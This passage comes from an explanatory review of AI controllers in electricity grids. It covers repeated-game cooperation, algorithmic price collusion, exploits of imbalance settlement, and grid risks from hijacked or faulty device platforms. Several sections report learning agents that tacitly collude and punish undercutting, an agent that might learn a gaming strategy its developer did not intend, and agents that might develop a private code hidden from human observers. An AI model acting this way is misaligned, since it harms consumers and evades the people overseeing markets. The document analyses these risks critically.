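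The households face the same choice every day, so they could take turns. Each would then pay $250 one day and $550 the next, or $400 on average. Whether this can last depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight a household gives to tomorrow's cost relative to today's. In the general version of the game, sharing the preferred hours costs each household 1 unit and moving alone costs 1 + p. The household that moves first pays 1 + p today, nothing tomorrow, 1 + p the day after, and so on. This is cheaper than paying 1 every day if

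(1 + p) ÷ (1 − δ²) < 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

which simplifies to p < δ. In the dollar example, one unit is $250 and p is 0.2, so taking turns can pay off for both if tomorrow's cost counts for more than a fifth of today's.

Learning controllers may not find this solution, however. Perera and colleagues modelled learning with *replicator dynamics*, in which strategies spread if they cost less than average. They ran 1,000 simulations from random starting mixtures, with p at 0.5. When δ was 0.51, most runs ended with everyone insisting on their preferred time. More runs ended in turn-taking when δ was 0.95. In a fuller simulation with Australian appliance and market data, the highest cost for six self-interested learning controllers over 130 test days was more than double the highest cost under central planning.

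The researchers then designed artificial agents that receive an extra reward during training for giving up a cheaper schedule, provided that the agent's own costs and everyone's costs are both below their recent averages. Each agent needs only the total demand and the price, not its neighbours' preferences. With this reward, the agents settled into taking turns even when δ was 0.51, and costs fell by about 25 per cent.

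### Households that don't delegate

When only one of two groups used these agents, both groups paid less than before, but at low values of δ the group without them gained more. This is *free-riding*, because the agents with the extra reward are more likely to move first and the others benefit from the uncrowded hours.

Under the paper's formulas, with p at 0.5 and δ at 0.51, the household that moves first saves less than 1 per cent, while the other saves 49 per cent. With δ at 0.95, they save 23 and 27 per cent respectively. Perera and colleagues consider very high values of δ unrealistic. But few households would value tomorrow's electricity bill at half of today's, so the smaller gap seems more plausible for neighbours who share a transformer for years, though less so for drivers who rarely use the same public charger twice.

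No people took part in the study. The "humans" are learning agents without the extra reward, and the tests of that reward involved two households or two large groups. The result is a good reason to try such agents on a street, but it doesn't show that they would work there, or that households would keep using them after noticing who benefits most.

### How sellers can learn to keep prices high

Sellers can face the same dilemma, but customers benefit if the sellers fail to cooperate. Suppose two companies sell battery power in a local market every evening. Each earns €1,000 if both bid high and €600 if both bid low. If only one bids low, it earns €1,400 and the other earns €200. On any single evening, a company earns more by bidding low, whatever the other does, so competition pushes both towards the low price.

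An algorithm that remembers recent prices can learn to bid high as long as the other does, respond to a low bid with two evenings of low bids, and then return to bidding high. When both do this, undercutting earns €1,400 on the first evening and €600 on each of the next two, or €2,600 in total, while continuing to bid high earns €3,000 over the same three evenings, so the high price lasts. The algorithms can sustain it without exchanging messages because the market price reveals when one has undercut the other.

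Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested learning algorithms in a simulated market for a storable good and applied the model to batteries. The algorithms aimed only for profit and learned only from past prices and their own earnings. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review that covers an earlier version of the work, describes prices above the competitive level among three firms using Q-learning, the method from the car-charging example. The effect weakened as more firms took part, so a market with a few large aggregators would be more exposed to it than one with thousands of independent home controllers.

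### Collusion or poor learning?

Abada and Lambin suggest that high prices in a simulation could come from imperfect exploration, meaning that the algorithms haven't tried the alternatives thoroughly enough. High prices alone therefore don't prove that the algorithms have learned to punish undercutting.

*Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) describes how exploration can distort what Q-learning algorithms learn about prices. An algorithm that tries a lower price briefly captures the whole market, so its stored estimate for that price rises above what the price can earn once the rival responds. The rival then switches prices until it undercuts the first algorithm. The two share the market at a high price only if both rebound to the same one, and no step in this process requires a threat.

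Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, make the objection more generally. They study symmetric games (all players have the same options and payoffs), including standard models of price competition. They prove that only a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player would lose by changing its choice alone, is *stochastically stable*. Roughly, this means that learners who rarely experiment will spend nearly all their time at that equilibrium in the long run. In the two-company example, the equilibrium is the low price. Xu and Zhao conclude that tacit collusion between algorithms comes from insufficient learning.

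Another theoretical paper, *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, points the other way. It gives conditions under which algorithms have a nonzero probability of learning to alternate between collusion and punishment. That probability could be small, so resolving the disagreement requires experiments that measure more than the price.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, ran such experiments. They simulated four power producers in 18 versions of a small electricity market, with different levels of demand, production costs and limits on the power lines. Their basic measure is the markup:

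price markup = (average price − competitive price) ÷ competitive price

Markups are measured against the competitive price, which is the price that would result if every producer bid its true cost. If the competitive price is €40, a price of €60 is a markup of 50 per cent. Markups were modest without limits on power line capacity and much higher with them. A high markup does not prove collusion, however, because a full line can leave customers dependent on one producer, which can then charge more without help from its rivals. The researchers therefore tested the producers' behaviour in three suspicious markets.

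| Test | Sign of collusion | Two low-demand markets | One medium-demand market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one producer to maximise its immediate profit | The others cut their bids, then return to high bids | Yes | No |
| Retrain with almost no memory or concern for the future | Bids fall | Not consistently, but the punishment disappeared | Bids barely changed |
| Let all producers maximise immediate profit in turn | They gain at first, then earn less than before | Mostly yes | No |

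In one low-demand market, a producer left the punishment to two others, so algorithms in a cartel can free-ride. The medium-demand market had high prices but none of these signs of collusion, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its markup to the power lines.

The punishment in the low-demand markets is good evidence that poor exploration doesn't explain everything. However, bids did not consistently fall in the second test, where the researchers had expected producers without memory to bid more competitively. Much of the markup there probably came from the power lines too.

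The training method more seriously weakens the claim that rivals can learn to collude independently. The producers trained with a central critic, but real competitors would not normally train their bidding software together. A cleaner test would give each producer only the information its own company could have.

Xu and Zhao's objection also has a practical limit, because customers could pay high prices for years if algorithms need much longer to learn to compete than the simulations lasted. Each simulated market ran for 100,000 auctions, which would take almost a year at one every five minutes. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could sometimes improve outcomes by requiring decentralised learning or intervening while the algorithms learn.

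### Rival batteries with the same software

Companies can also rent the same bidding software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied large grid batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market from April 2025 to February 2026. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider was known.

Batteries with the same software tended to change their bids together. For batteries in the same region, the average correlation in the timing of bid changes rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after July 2025, when the market operator began publishing more information about how much energy the batteries held. The new information also helped batteries respond to shortages. Software that considered only each owner's profit could still produce similar bids if it used similar forecasts and formulas.

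Eschenbaum therefore tested whether the bids protected other owners' profits. For thousands of evening intervals, the paper takes some of the power that a battery had offered just above the market price, moves it down to that price and recalculates the market. Suppose this change would have earned the owner $100 but cost other owners with the same software $120 by lowering the price. An owner interested only in its own profit should have made the change. Holding back makes sense only if

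own gain + λ × change in the other owners' profit ≤ 0

Here λ is the *conduct parameter*, the weight that other owners' profit appears to have in the battery's bids, relative to its own owner's profit. A value of 0 means no weight and 1 means equal weight. In this invented case, λ would have to be at least 100 ÷ 120, or about 0.83.

The estimate was close to 1 when one provider's software controlled roughly 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30 per cent, there was no sign of the effect. Above 70 per cent, too few intervals had several owners for a reliable test. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, a small sum for a national electricity market.

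The paper compares the result with 500 artificial groups of batteries that used different software but had similar capacity near the market price. None explained the withheld power as well as the groups with shared software, so the result is less likely to reflect only a general wish for high prices. A hidden cost for individual owners is harder to rule out. For Fluence at shares of 30 to 40 per cent, a cost of $8 per megawatt-hour would explain the bids equally well, and the paper's estimates of the value of stored energy can shift by about $11.

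This is the strongest field evidence for any of the three forms of behaviour, but it comes from one economist's working paper. The paper measures a pattern in the bids but doesn't establish how the software produced it or whether either provider intended it. It also doesn't show separate algorithms learning to punish one another, because the pattern could come from one product used by many customers.

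Eschenbaum cites a 2024 staff paper by the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules. The paper argues that algorithmic bidding is already widespread and that the market is increasingly vulnerable to algorithmic collusion. As Eschenbaum describes it, the paper does not find that particular companies colluded.

The study covers large batteries. An aggregator that bids thousands of home batteries together is a single seller, so its market share is easy to see. But a similar problem could arise if several aggregators used the same bidding product, because counting the companies would make the market look more competitive than it was.

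### Exploiting the quarter-hour

A controller can game the market without a partner or a dominant market share. Belgian and Dutch companies settle their deviations by the quarter-hour, but briefly using expensive reserves within that period can change the price a lot.

Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, calculated how a company could use a 10 MW battery to exploit imbalance settlement. The basic strategy is to make the grid's imbalance worse when this strongly affects the price, then make up for it during the rest of the quarter-hour. The company's total for the quarter-hour stays the same, but it receives a better price.

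In one Belgian quarter-hour with too much power on the grid, the strategy moved the calculated price from about −€85 to −€351 per megawatt-hour. Companies are paid to take surplus power when the price is negative. The battery charged at an average of 2.6 MW, or 0.65 MWh over the 15 minutes, so the price change was worth about €173. The paper gives €693, apparently because it multiplies the price change by 2.6 MW instead of 0.65 MWh. The strategy still raises earnings in the calculation, but the gain is a quarter of the published figure.

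The effect was stronger in the Netherlands, where the most extreme price in a quarter-hour can apply to the whole period. In one example there, the battery worsened the imbalance for most of the quarter-hour and still earned more.

These calculations cover selected periods in 2023 and assume perfect knowledge of the coming minutes. Real companies receive the data late and could lose money by guessing wrong. Karimi Madahi and colleagues claim only that the strategy is possible "in theory", and they present no evidence that a company used it.

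Better forecasts would make the strategy easier to use. A learning agent with a reward like the one Elia gave its bots might also find it without its developer intending that. About 2,500 home batteries at 4 kW each would match the study's battery in power, so an aggregator could have enough to try the strategy.

The researchers suggest shortening the settlement period to five minutes, so that a harmful minute has a larger effect on the company's total. They also suggest taking into account how many minutes a company helped the grid. They don't test either idea in the paper.

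### The Fraunhofer scenarios

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, combines several of these problems in scenarios of a future power grid. The researchers look for *emergent* behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its separate parts. They built the scenarios from recent work on AI and took no measurements on a grid.

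The grid scenario contains four patterns. The evidence for them from other research is uneven:

| Pattern in the scenario | Independent evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Herding and volatile markets | The Dutch reserve swings of 2024 | Field evidence of overreaction, not specifically by AI |
| Tacit collusion | The tests by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou and the Australian data from Eschenbaum | Punishment in simulation; restrained bidding in the field among batteries with shared software |
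| Chaotic markets with different kinds of AI agents | Irregular load swings in Nazir and Hiskens' simulated thermostat auction | Simulation only, with simple bidding formulas instead of varied AI agents |
| Communication that agents develop themselves | No direct test in the bidding experiments | A scenario |

In *emergent communication*, agents develop signals whose meaning no programmer chose. For example, two trading agents might come to use the last digit of a bid to signal when they will raise prices, while people watching the market would see ordinary bids. By contrast, engineers designed the messages that the voltage controllers use to exchange measurements.

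For such a code to harm a power grid, the agents would need a channel that carries enough information, a reason to cooperate and enough repeated contact to learn the signals. The code would also have to escape notice and lead to actions large enough to affect prices or equipment. Several of these conditions are realistic. Electricity markets repeat the same auction every few minutes, and the agents in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulation could see the price at every point on the network. Large batteries can move prices. In Eschenbaum's data, the most profitable change to one battery's bid would typically have moved the regional price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour.

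There is no comparable evidence that agents move from using public prices to using a private code. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's producers could not exchange messages when they bid, and the experiment was not designed to detect a code, so it provides little evidence about whether one could develop. It does show that agents can keep prices high without a code, so secret messages are a less urgent concern than the prices themselves.

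Darius and colleagues also say that a mistake in an AI-run grid could cause, for example, a widespread blackout. None of the evidence for herding, collusion or gaming shows effects that severe.

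## What could one faulty or hijacked platform do to the grid?

A company that controls devices in hundreds of thousands of homes can switch them all at once with a single mistaken command, even if every device is working properly. An intruder who took over the company's software could do the same on purpose. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault affects many devices that look independent.

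Suppose 1,000 air conditioners each have a separate fault that makes them start by mistake on one day in a hundred, at random. About ten start on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 25. If the fault is instead in the platform that controls them, none start by mistake on 99 days, and all 1,000 start together on the hundredth. The average is still ten a day, but on the bad day the grid has to cope with a hundred times that number.

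The common cause could be a cloud service that sends a wrong command, a software update that puts the same error into every device, or a factory setting that has no effect until unusual conditions trigger it. Devices from rival brands can fail from the same cause if they use the same cloud provider or follow the same technical rule.

Grid operators prepare for large failures using the *N−1 criterion*, which requires the grid to keep running after it loses any one component, such as a power station or a transmission line. A thermostat company's cloud service is not a grid component, so operators can easily overlook it in this planning.

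### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

The best historical example comes from Germany, and it didn't involve a cloud service or AI. From 2005 and 2006, German rules required generators on low-voltage networks, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The rule did little harm while solar was a tiny part of the supply, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar, around 70 per cent of it on low-voltage networks, according to Michael Döring of Ecofys, a consultancy that studied the problem.

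The whole grid shares one frequency, so these systems would have switched off together. If a 2 GW surplus had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day and 9 GW of solar had then switched off, the grid would have been 7 GW short. The reserves of the whole European grid could cover a sudden loss of about 3 GW.

The 2 GW surplus is invented, but the 9 GW comes from an Ecofys study cited in *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi). Döring gives a worst case of about 14 GW, probably partly because Germany was adding solar quickly. The trigger was also realistic, since the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006.

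From January 2012, new solar systems had to use different settings. That July, an ordinance gave network companies until the end of 2014 to retrofit about 400,000 existing systems larger than 10 kW. Most needed only a software update or a new frequency setting. But as FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) had pointed out, nobody could convert them automatically, so the network companies had to contact each owner and send a qualified installer. Ecofys put the cost at €175 million, or about €440 per system, plus administration. Electricity customers paid through network charges and a renewable energy levy.

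Döring expected installers to retrofit 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month. Even at the faster rate, the work would take three years, but the ordinance allowed less than two and a half. pv magazine (2014) reported in August that about half of the systems were finished. According to pv Europe, the retrofitted systems now switch off at different frequencies, and newer ones reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises.

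Another study found the same mistake at low frequencies. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already be short of power. In December 2014, the German cabinet approved a rule requiring the operators of about 21,000 plants to change their settings.

A manufacturer with internet-connected inverters could now correct such a setting in hours instead of years, or introduce a wrong one just as quickly.

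### A simulated command across the western United States

In *Bulk Electric Power System Risks From Coordinated Edge Devices* (2021), Kenyon, Maguire and colleagues at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) simulated how a sudden command from one cloud platform would affect the interconnected grid that serves 14 western US states. They estimated home air-conditioning load at more than 3,000 locations and assumed that the platform controlled 10, 15 or 20 per cent of it.

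The result depended heavily on whether small solar systems then stayed connected. *Ride-through* is the ability of a generator or inverter to stay connected during a disturbance in voltage or frequency. The researchers ran every case with two sets of ride-through settings. With the tolerant settings, solar systems stayed connected through almost any disturbance. The sensitive settings, which came from a study by the Californian utility PG&E, made them disconnect after smaller deviations, and systems that disconnected because of frequency did not reconnect.

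The spring case represents 7:50 on an April morning, when the total load was 117 GW and hardly any home air conditioners were running. The platform switched all its air conditioners to full power at the same instant.

| Share of home air conditioning | Sudden extra load | Solar lost, tolerant settings | Solar lost, sensitive settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2.3 GW | None | None |
| 15% | 3.5 GW | None | All 7,310 MW |
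| 20% | 4.7 GW | 55 MW, which later returned | All 7,310 MW |

(The 2.3 GW is scaled from the other two steps.) Planners of the western grid prepare for a sudden loss of 2.75 GW, the output of two reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. With the sensitive settings, the 3.5 GW step turned into a shortfall of 10.8 GW, nearly four times the loss they prepare for. The frequency plunged within seconds, and the simulation stopped converging on a solution. That suggests a collapse, but it doesn't show how far a real blackout would have spread.

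The platform starts the air conditioners together, and the resulting frequency drop makes the solar systems disconnect together, much as they would have in Germany. That is why none of the solar systems disconnect at 10 per cent but all of them do at 15 per cent. With the tolerant settings, the solar systems stayed on, but the same 3.5 GW step in demand still pushed the frequency lower than the loss of two reactors would have.

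On a summer afternoon, with a total load of 192 GW and about half of the home air conditioners already running, the frequency changed less. Switching the platform's air conditioners off caused no solar losses in any of the cases, which is reassuring because an ordinary demand response event starts that way. But at 20 per cent, switching them on added 3.4 GW and lowered the voltage so much that about 1.7 GW of solar disconnected under the sensitive settings, which lowered the voltage further. More than 600 of the model's 21,000 connection points stayed below 75 per cent of normal voltage for over 40 seconds. So many motors stopped that total load fell and the frequency rose.

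In the worst summer case, the platform switched everything off and then, 39 seconds later, everything on, which roughly doubled the upward step in demand. With 20 per cent of home air conditioning under the platform's control and the sensitive settings in use, all 9,680 MW of small-scale solar disconnected and the grid broke apart.

### How much of this could really happen?

The simulation has several weaknesses, most of which make the danger look larger. It switches every air conditioner at the same moment, but real commands would arrive at different times because internet delays vary. Some thermostats would be offline, and many compressors have to wait several minutes before restarting, which would spread out the 39-second reversal. The platform would also have to make air conditioners run on a cool April morning, which would take more than changing the setting by a couple of degrees.

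One platform would also need a very large market share. Kenyon and colleagues estimated that connected thermostats of all brands controlled roughly 25 per cent of US home air-conditioning demand. At that level, a company would need three-fifths of the connected-thermostat market to control 15 per cent of that demand. But connected thermostats have become more common since then, and companies want to control more of the home. *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches 'whole-home' virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) describes such a plan at Everyday Electric.

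The grid data come from planning cases drawn up in 2012. The researchers argue that the amount of small-scale solar is still realistic, because California alone had an estimated 8 GW by 2019, but they are less sure about its location. Their solar model treats the inverters at each connection point as one group, so it doesn't capture differences between manufacturers. On the other hand, they left out the surge of current when a compressor starts, which would lower the voltage further.

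The most important omission is probably *load shedding*, the emergency disconnection of whole districts. The researchers left it out to compare the cases fairly, but this means the simulation shows what would happen if the grid's main emergency protection did nothing.

### The dispute over device botnets

Load shedding is also central to a dispute about hijacked appliances. A *botnet* is a large group of internet-connected devices that an intruder controls without their owners' knowledge. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated what a botnet of air conditioners and water heaters could do to a grid. In a very small model of the western US grid, a 30 per cent rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid in summer 2008, a 1 per cent rise led to 263 line failures and cut off 86 per cent of the load.

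The device counts make these results look more alarming than they are. Soltan and colleagues calculate that the 30 per cent rise would take about 90,000 air conditioners, but their model has only nine connection points. Raising the 117 GW spring load in the NREL simulation by 30 per cent would take about 35 million air conditioners at 1 kW each.

In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated the experiment on a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The model included load shedding and the equipment that protects generators and lines.

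| Sudden change in demand | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% rise (823 MW) | Frequency falls from 60 to about 59.9 Hz; no protection acts |
| 10% rise (8.2 GW) | Load shedding cuts off 5% of demand and the grid stabilises |
| 30% rise | Up to 25% of demand loses power and the grid splits into regions, but there is no complete blackout |
| 30% fall | A quarter of generation disconnects, then the frequency returns to near 60 Hz |

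The clearest evidence comes from a test by Huang and colleagues, who raised demand by 15 per cent on the same nine-point grid model that Soltan and colleagues had used. Without load shedding (deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the grid running), all the generators disconnected and the whole model blacked out. With load shedding, 15 per cent of customers' demand was cut off, but every generator stayed connected.

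They also treated overloaded lines differently. In the Polish simulation, a line failed as soon as it carried more than its rated capacity. Real lines can usually tolerate an overload for a while, so Huang and colleagues used a standard formula for the delay before a relay disconnects one:

delay in seconds = 0.05 × 0.14 ÷ ((current ÷ threshold)^0.02 − 1)

The line disconnects after about seven seconds if the current is 5 per cent above the threshold, and in less than a second if it is 50 per cent above.

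Huang and colleagues' main objection to the Polish result is that the model did not meet the N−1 criterion. A 1 per cent rise in demand in that model is 210 MW, and a grid that meets the criterion should survive the loss of a power station larger than that. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, nearly four times 1 per cent of its peak demand. The objection seems right, and it makes the 86 per cent figure a poor guide to what a small botnet could do.

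Their own results may be somewhat optimistic. They set the relay threshold at twice each line's limit, which keeps overloaded lines in service for longer than a lower threshold would. They also assumed that all the protection equipment works correctly, although they acknowledge that it has sometimes malfunctioned in past blackouts. They spread the extra demand evenly over the grid, so the results don't cover a concentration in one city. Because the grid's operator required confidentiality, other researchers cannot easily check the model.

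Of the two larger studies, Huang and colleagues modelled load shedding but not solar systems that disconnect early, while Kenyon and colleagues modelled the disconnections but not load shedding. The 10.8 GW shortfall in the NREL case is about 9 per cent of the spring load. Under the Texas rules that Huang and colleagues used, load shedding can cut off up to 25 per cent, so it might contain this shortfall, though millions of people would lose power. A serious outage of that kind is probably more likely than the complete collapse of the western grid. A simulation of both effects would be a better test.

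Grid operators can also prepare for a sudden change in demand. *Protecting the grid against MAD attacks* proposes setting each power station's output so that such a change would not overload any line. If the lines can tolerate a short overload, operators could instead check beforehand that the power stations could clear it in time.

### Outages and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Real platform failures have so far mostly inconvenienced people. On May 15, 2026, Google Nest users in the United States and parts of Europe reported that they could not control their thermostats remotely, according to International Business Times' *Google Nest Down*. The problem lasted several hours. Nobody outside Google knows how many homes lost remote control, because the evidence comes from users' complaints and the company's status page showed every service working.

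Such an outage is much less dangerous than the simulated command because it doesn't start thousands of compressors. It would mainly affect the grid by preventing an aggregator from reaching its thermostats when it needed them. Losing a few hundred megawatts of promised demand reduction on a hot evening would matter, but operators could plan for it as they do for a power station that fails to start.

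A company can also end a service deliberately. In January 2026, Belkin shut down the cloud service for many of its WeMo smart plugs and other devices, and their app stopped working. *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that devices already set up with Apple's HomeKit could keep working over the home's own network. Local control is a useful defence for a thermostat or car charger, because the device can continue on a sensible schedule without the company's servers.

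There is less evidence about faulty updates. International Business Times reports that recent Google updates had sometimes made devices less stable, but it doesn't link any of them to the May disruption. The German case is a better example of how a shared setting could threaten a grid.

The most serious recent attack hit energy companies in Poland on December 29, 2025. Intruders damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency response teams. The network companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The intruders also tried to destroy data at a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people, but security software blocked the attempt and the plant kept supplying heat.

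CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) later disclosed an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating. One cause was a network configuration error that is common at Polish organisations with similar systems, so the same weakness could affect many sites.

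CERT Polska says the intruders in the December attack had enough access to interrupt generation at 30 Polish wind and solar farms, but that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. The technical evidence on the farms therefore does not support a Polish minister's claim, reported by europe.pub, that the attack came "very close to a blackout".

CERT Polska links the attack to a group that Western analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service. But the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

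The attack shows how sites with different owners can fail together, although it did not involve home devices. Many of the farms used the same makes of equipment with the factory passwords unchanged. Unique passwords, two-step login and devices that check updates before installing them would make such an attack harder. An aggregator needs the same protections for its own platform.

Attackers have caused blackouts before, but through electricity companies rather than thermostats or water heaters. Huang and colleagues describe the December 2015 attack on three Ukrainian network companies, which left about 225,000 customers without power. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for more than an hour. In both cases, the intruders reached the grid's own control systems.

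### The Iberian blackout

The largest recent European blackout also had other causes. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* summarises the official inquiry. Spain lost 25.6 GW of load and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5.9 GW and took 12 hours.

A panel of 49 experts carried out the inquiry for ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. It found that several causes combined, including oscillations, poor control of voltage and reactive power, rapid reductions in output and the disconnection of generators in Spain. Home controllers were not among the causes, but Digital Substation also lists protection settings and operators' limited information about small generators among the failures. Both would matter if a platform error hit a grid with a lot of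 rooftop solar.

No official inquiry is known to have traced a blackout to home thermostats, batteries or car chargers. That is only modestly reassuring, because large fleets are so new. But these fleets are still small compared with the failures that grid operators plan for. The record 745 MW from Sunrun's and Tesla's home batteries in California is about a quarter of the 2,750 MW loss that the western grid has to withstand. If a fault had switched all those batteries from discharging to charging at the same power, the change would have been about 1,500 MW, a little over half of that loss.

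## Which designs stop controllers from acting in step, and what do they cost?

A cheap tariff and a faulty platform can both start thousands of devices at once, but the damage can differ. A sudden step in load disturbs the frequency of the whole grid within seconds, while a peak that lasts for hours overheats a street's transformer, and few safeguards help with both problems.

| Safeguard | What it helps against | Best evidence |
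|---|---|---|
| Randomised delay of a few minutes | Sudden steps in load | In use in Britain, but little field data on its effect |
| Staggered tariff windows | New peaks that last for hours | Simulation |
| Managed charging with deadlines | New peaks that last for hours | Field trials |
| Charges on peak capacity | Very high power use in single homes | Simulation, and one field trial with no clear benefit for groups of homes |
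| Time-varying network charges | Evening peaks | Mixed results in the field and in simulation |
| Limits set by the local network | Overloaded transformers and lines | Simulation; field projects in Australia |
| Fleet ramp limits | Sudden steps caused by a platform | A Dutch limit on single installations, with unclear results |
| Varied settings and software | Devices that switch together | Mostly simulation |
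| Staged release and joint testing | Faulty software | Ordinary software practice |

### Randomised delay

Suppose 100,000 car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, start at midnight, when a cheap rate begins. Load jumps by 700 MW, and the fast reserves have to cover all of it. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, load rises by about 70 MW a minute, which slower reserves and power stations can follow.

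The delay does nothing for the peak itself. If the starts are spread evenly over a window that is longer than the charging time, the peak is:

peak load = full load × charging time ÷ length of the window

Spreading start times over a window shorter than the charging time does not lower the peak, because all the cars still end up charging at once. A car that needs 20 kWh charges for almost three hours at 7 kW. With a ten-minute window starting at midnight, all 100,000 cars are charging by 12:10 a.m., and the load stays at 700 MW until about 2:50 a.m. Halving the peak would take a window of nearly six hours.

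Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, simulated a German rural feeder in winter on which 30 per cent of homes had an electric car. When all the cars started charging at 6 p.m., the transformer reached 137.6 per cent of its rating. Random start times reduced this to 78.5 per cent. When software minimised each home's bill, the transformer reached 253.2 per cent. (Hirth's review gives 112 per cent for random starts in the same study, which would still be an overload.)

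In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds by default and to be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds. Spreading the delay over 1,800 seconds would cut the ramp in the example to 23 MW a minute. The default delays charging by five minutes on average, which hardly matters overnight.

With enough cars, load rises steeply even when chargers' start times are spread out. NESO, Britain's grid operator, cites scenarios of 12 to 26 million electric cars in 2035. If 2 per cent of their chargers started at once, load would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. NESO expects random delays to soften such jumps but warns that price-driven charging could still cause rapid ramps of several gigawatts. If a cheap rate started 20 per cent of the chargers, load would rise by 1.7 to 3.6 GW every minute, even with the ten-minute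 delay.

It is also unclear how well the British rule works in practice. Manufacturers reported in early 2023 that over 90 per cent of charger models had the required features, apart from security features. But the UK Government's *Smart charging process evaluation findings report* found that use of the randomised delay still appeared "immature".

ev.energy, a charging software company, offers to apply the delay from its own platform, which saves charger makers work. But a fault or an intruder on that platform could remove the delay from every charger at once. The British rules require chargers to allow remote changes to the maximum delay, which creates a similar weakness. A minimum delay stored in the charger, which no remote command could remove, would be safer.

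A utility can also adjust the rate at which chargers randomly start. *Robust Broadcast-Communication Control of Electric Vehicle Charging* (2010) proposes doing this with a slow one-way broadcast, raising or lowering the rate to match the circuit's spare capacity. Faster communication brought diminishing returns in its analysis, so the equipment could be cheap.

### Staggered windows and deadlines

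Staggered tariffs give different groups of customers different cheap hours. If the 100,000 cars each need two hours of charging, and a third start at 11 p.m., a third at 1 a.m. and a third at 3 a.m., the peak falls from 700 MW to 233 MW.

Hirth summarises a South Australian simulation by Wu and colleagues in which every home had an electric car and cheap charging began at 1 a.m. for all of them. This overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with five under a flat tariff. Staggering the start times avoided the overloads.

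The groups have to be balanced on each street, which a retailer may not be able to arrange. If ten cars share a transformer and a coin toss puts each into one of two charging windows, the chance that seven or more share a window is 34 per cent. Neighbours may also object to paying different prices for the same hour, and some cars will miss the hours when wind power is cheapest.

Software can schedule charging more flexibly around a driver's deadline than within a fixed window. In *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging*, Alexeenko and Bitar (2021) tested a menu that offered drivers lower prices the longer they agreed to wait. Software then spread out the charging to flatten the total load while meeting every deadline. On average, drivers accepted delays of more than eight hours, and participation remained stable throughout the pilot.

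The managed charging in Alberta, which halved overloads, supports the same conclusion. Managed charging has better field evidence than staggered windows, but drivers have to trust a central system, and that system needs data on which cars share a transformer. Otherwise a new peak can still form, as it did in the British trial.

### Charges on peak capacity

A capacity charge depends on the highest power a home draws, not just on how much energy it uses. Suppose the network company charges €4 a month for each kilowatt of a home's highest demand. If the car sets that peak, charging at 4 kW instead of 11 kW saves €28 a month. But a car that needs 20 kWh then takes five hours to charge instead of just under two.

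Several simulations in Hirth's review support the idea. In a Swedish study by Lundblad and colleagues, charging a fully electric car fleet when market prices were lowest raised the average peak on local grids by 73 per cent. Adding a monthly fee based on peak power reduced the increase to 10 per cent.

Homes can still peak at the same time even if each one's peak is limited. Geske and colleagues simulated a street in Luxembourg where households paid for a chosen amount of capacity and also followed hourly market prices. When 60 per cent of households responded to those prices, the transformer was overloaded for 970 hours a year.

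The main field test is the Dutch trial with 600 households. According to Hirth's summary, the round-the-clock version of the trial's fee on high consumption had no effect on groups of ten homes.

The charge reduces flexibility because it discourages fast charging even on a windy night when the street's transformer is nearly idle. In Hirth's simulation, halving the cars' charging power cut the adjusted rise in the peak from 260 to 102 per cent with fixed prices, but only from 5 per cent to zero with price feedback. If feedback works as well as he expects, most streets would gain little from slower charging.

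### Time-varying network charges

A network company can also raise its charges at busy times and lower them at night. According to Hirth, this usual remedy makes the local peaks from home batteries worse.

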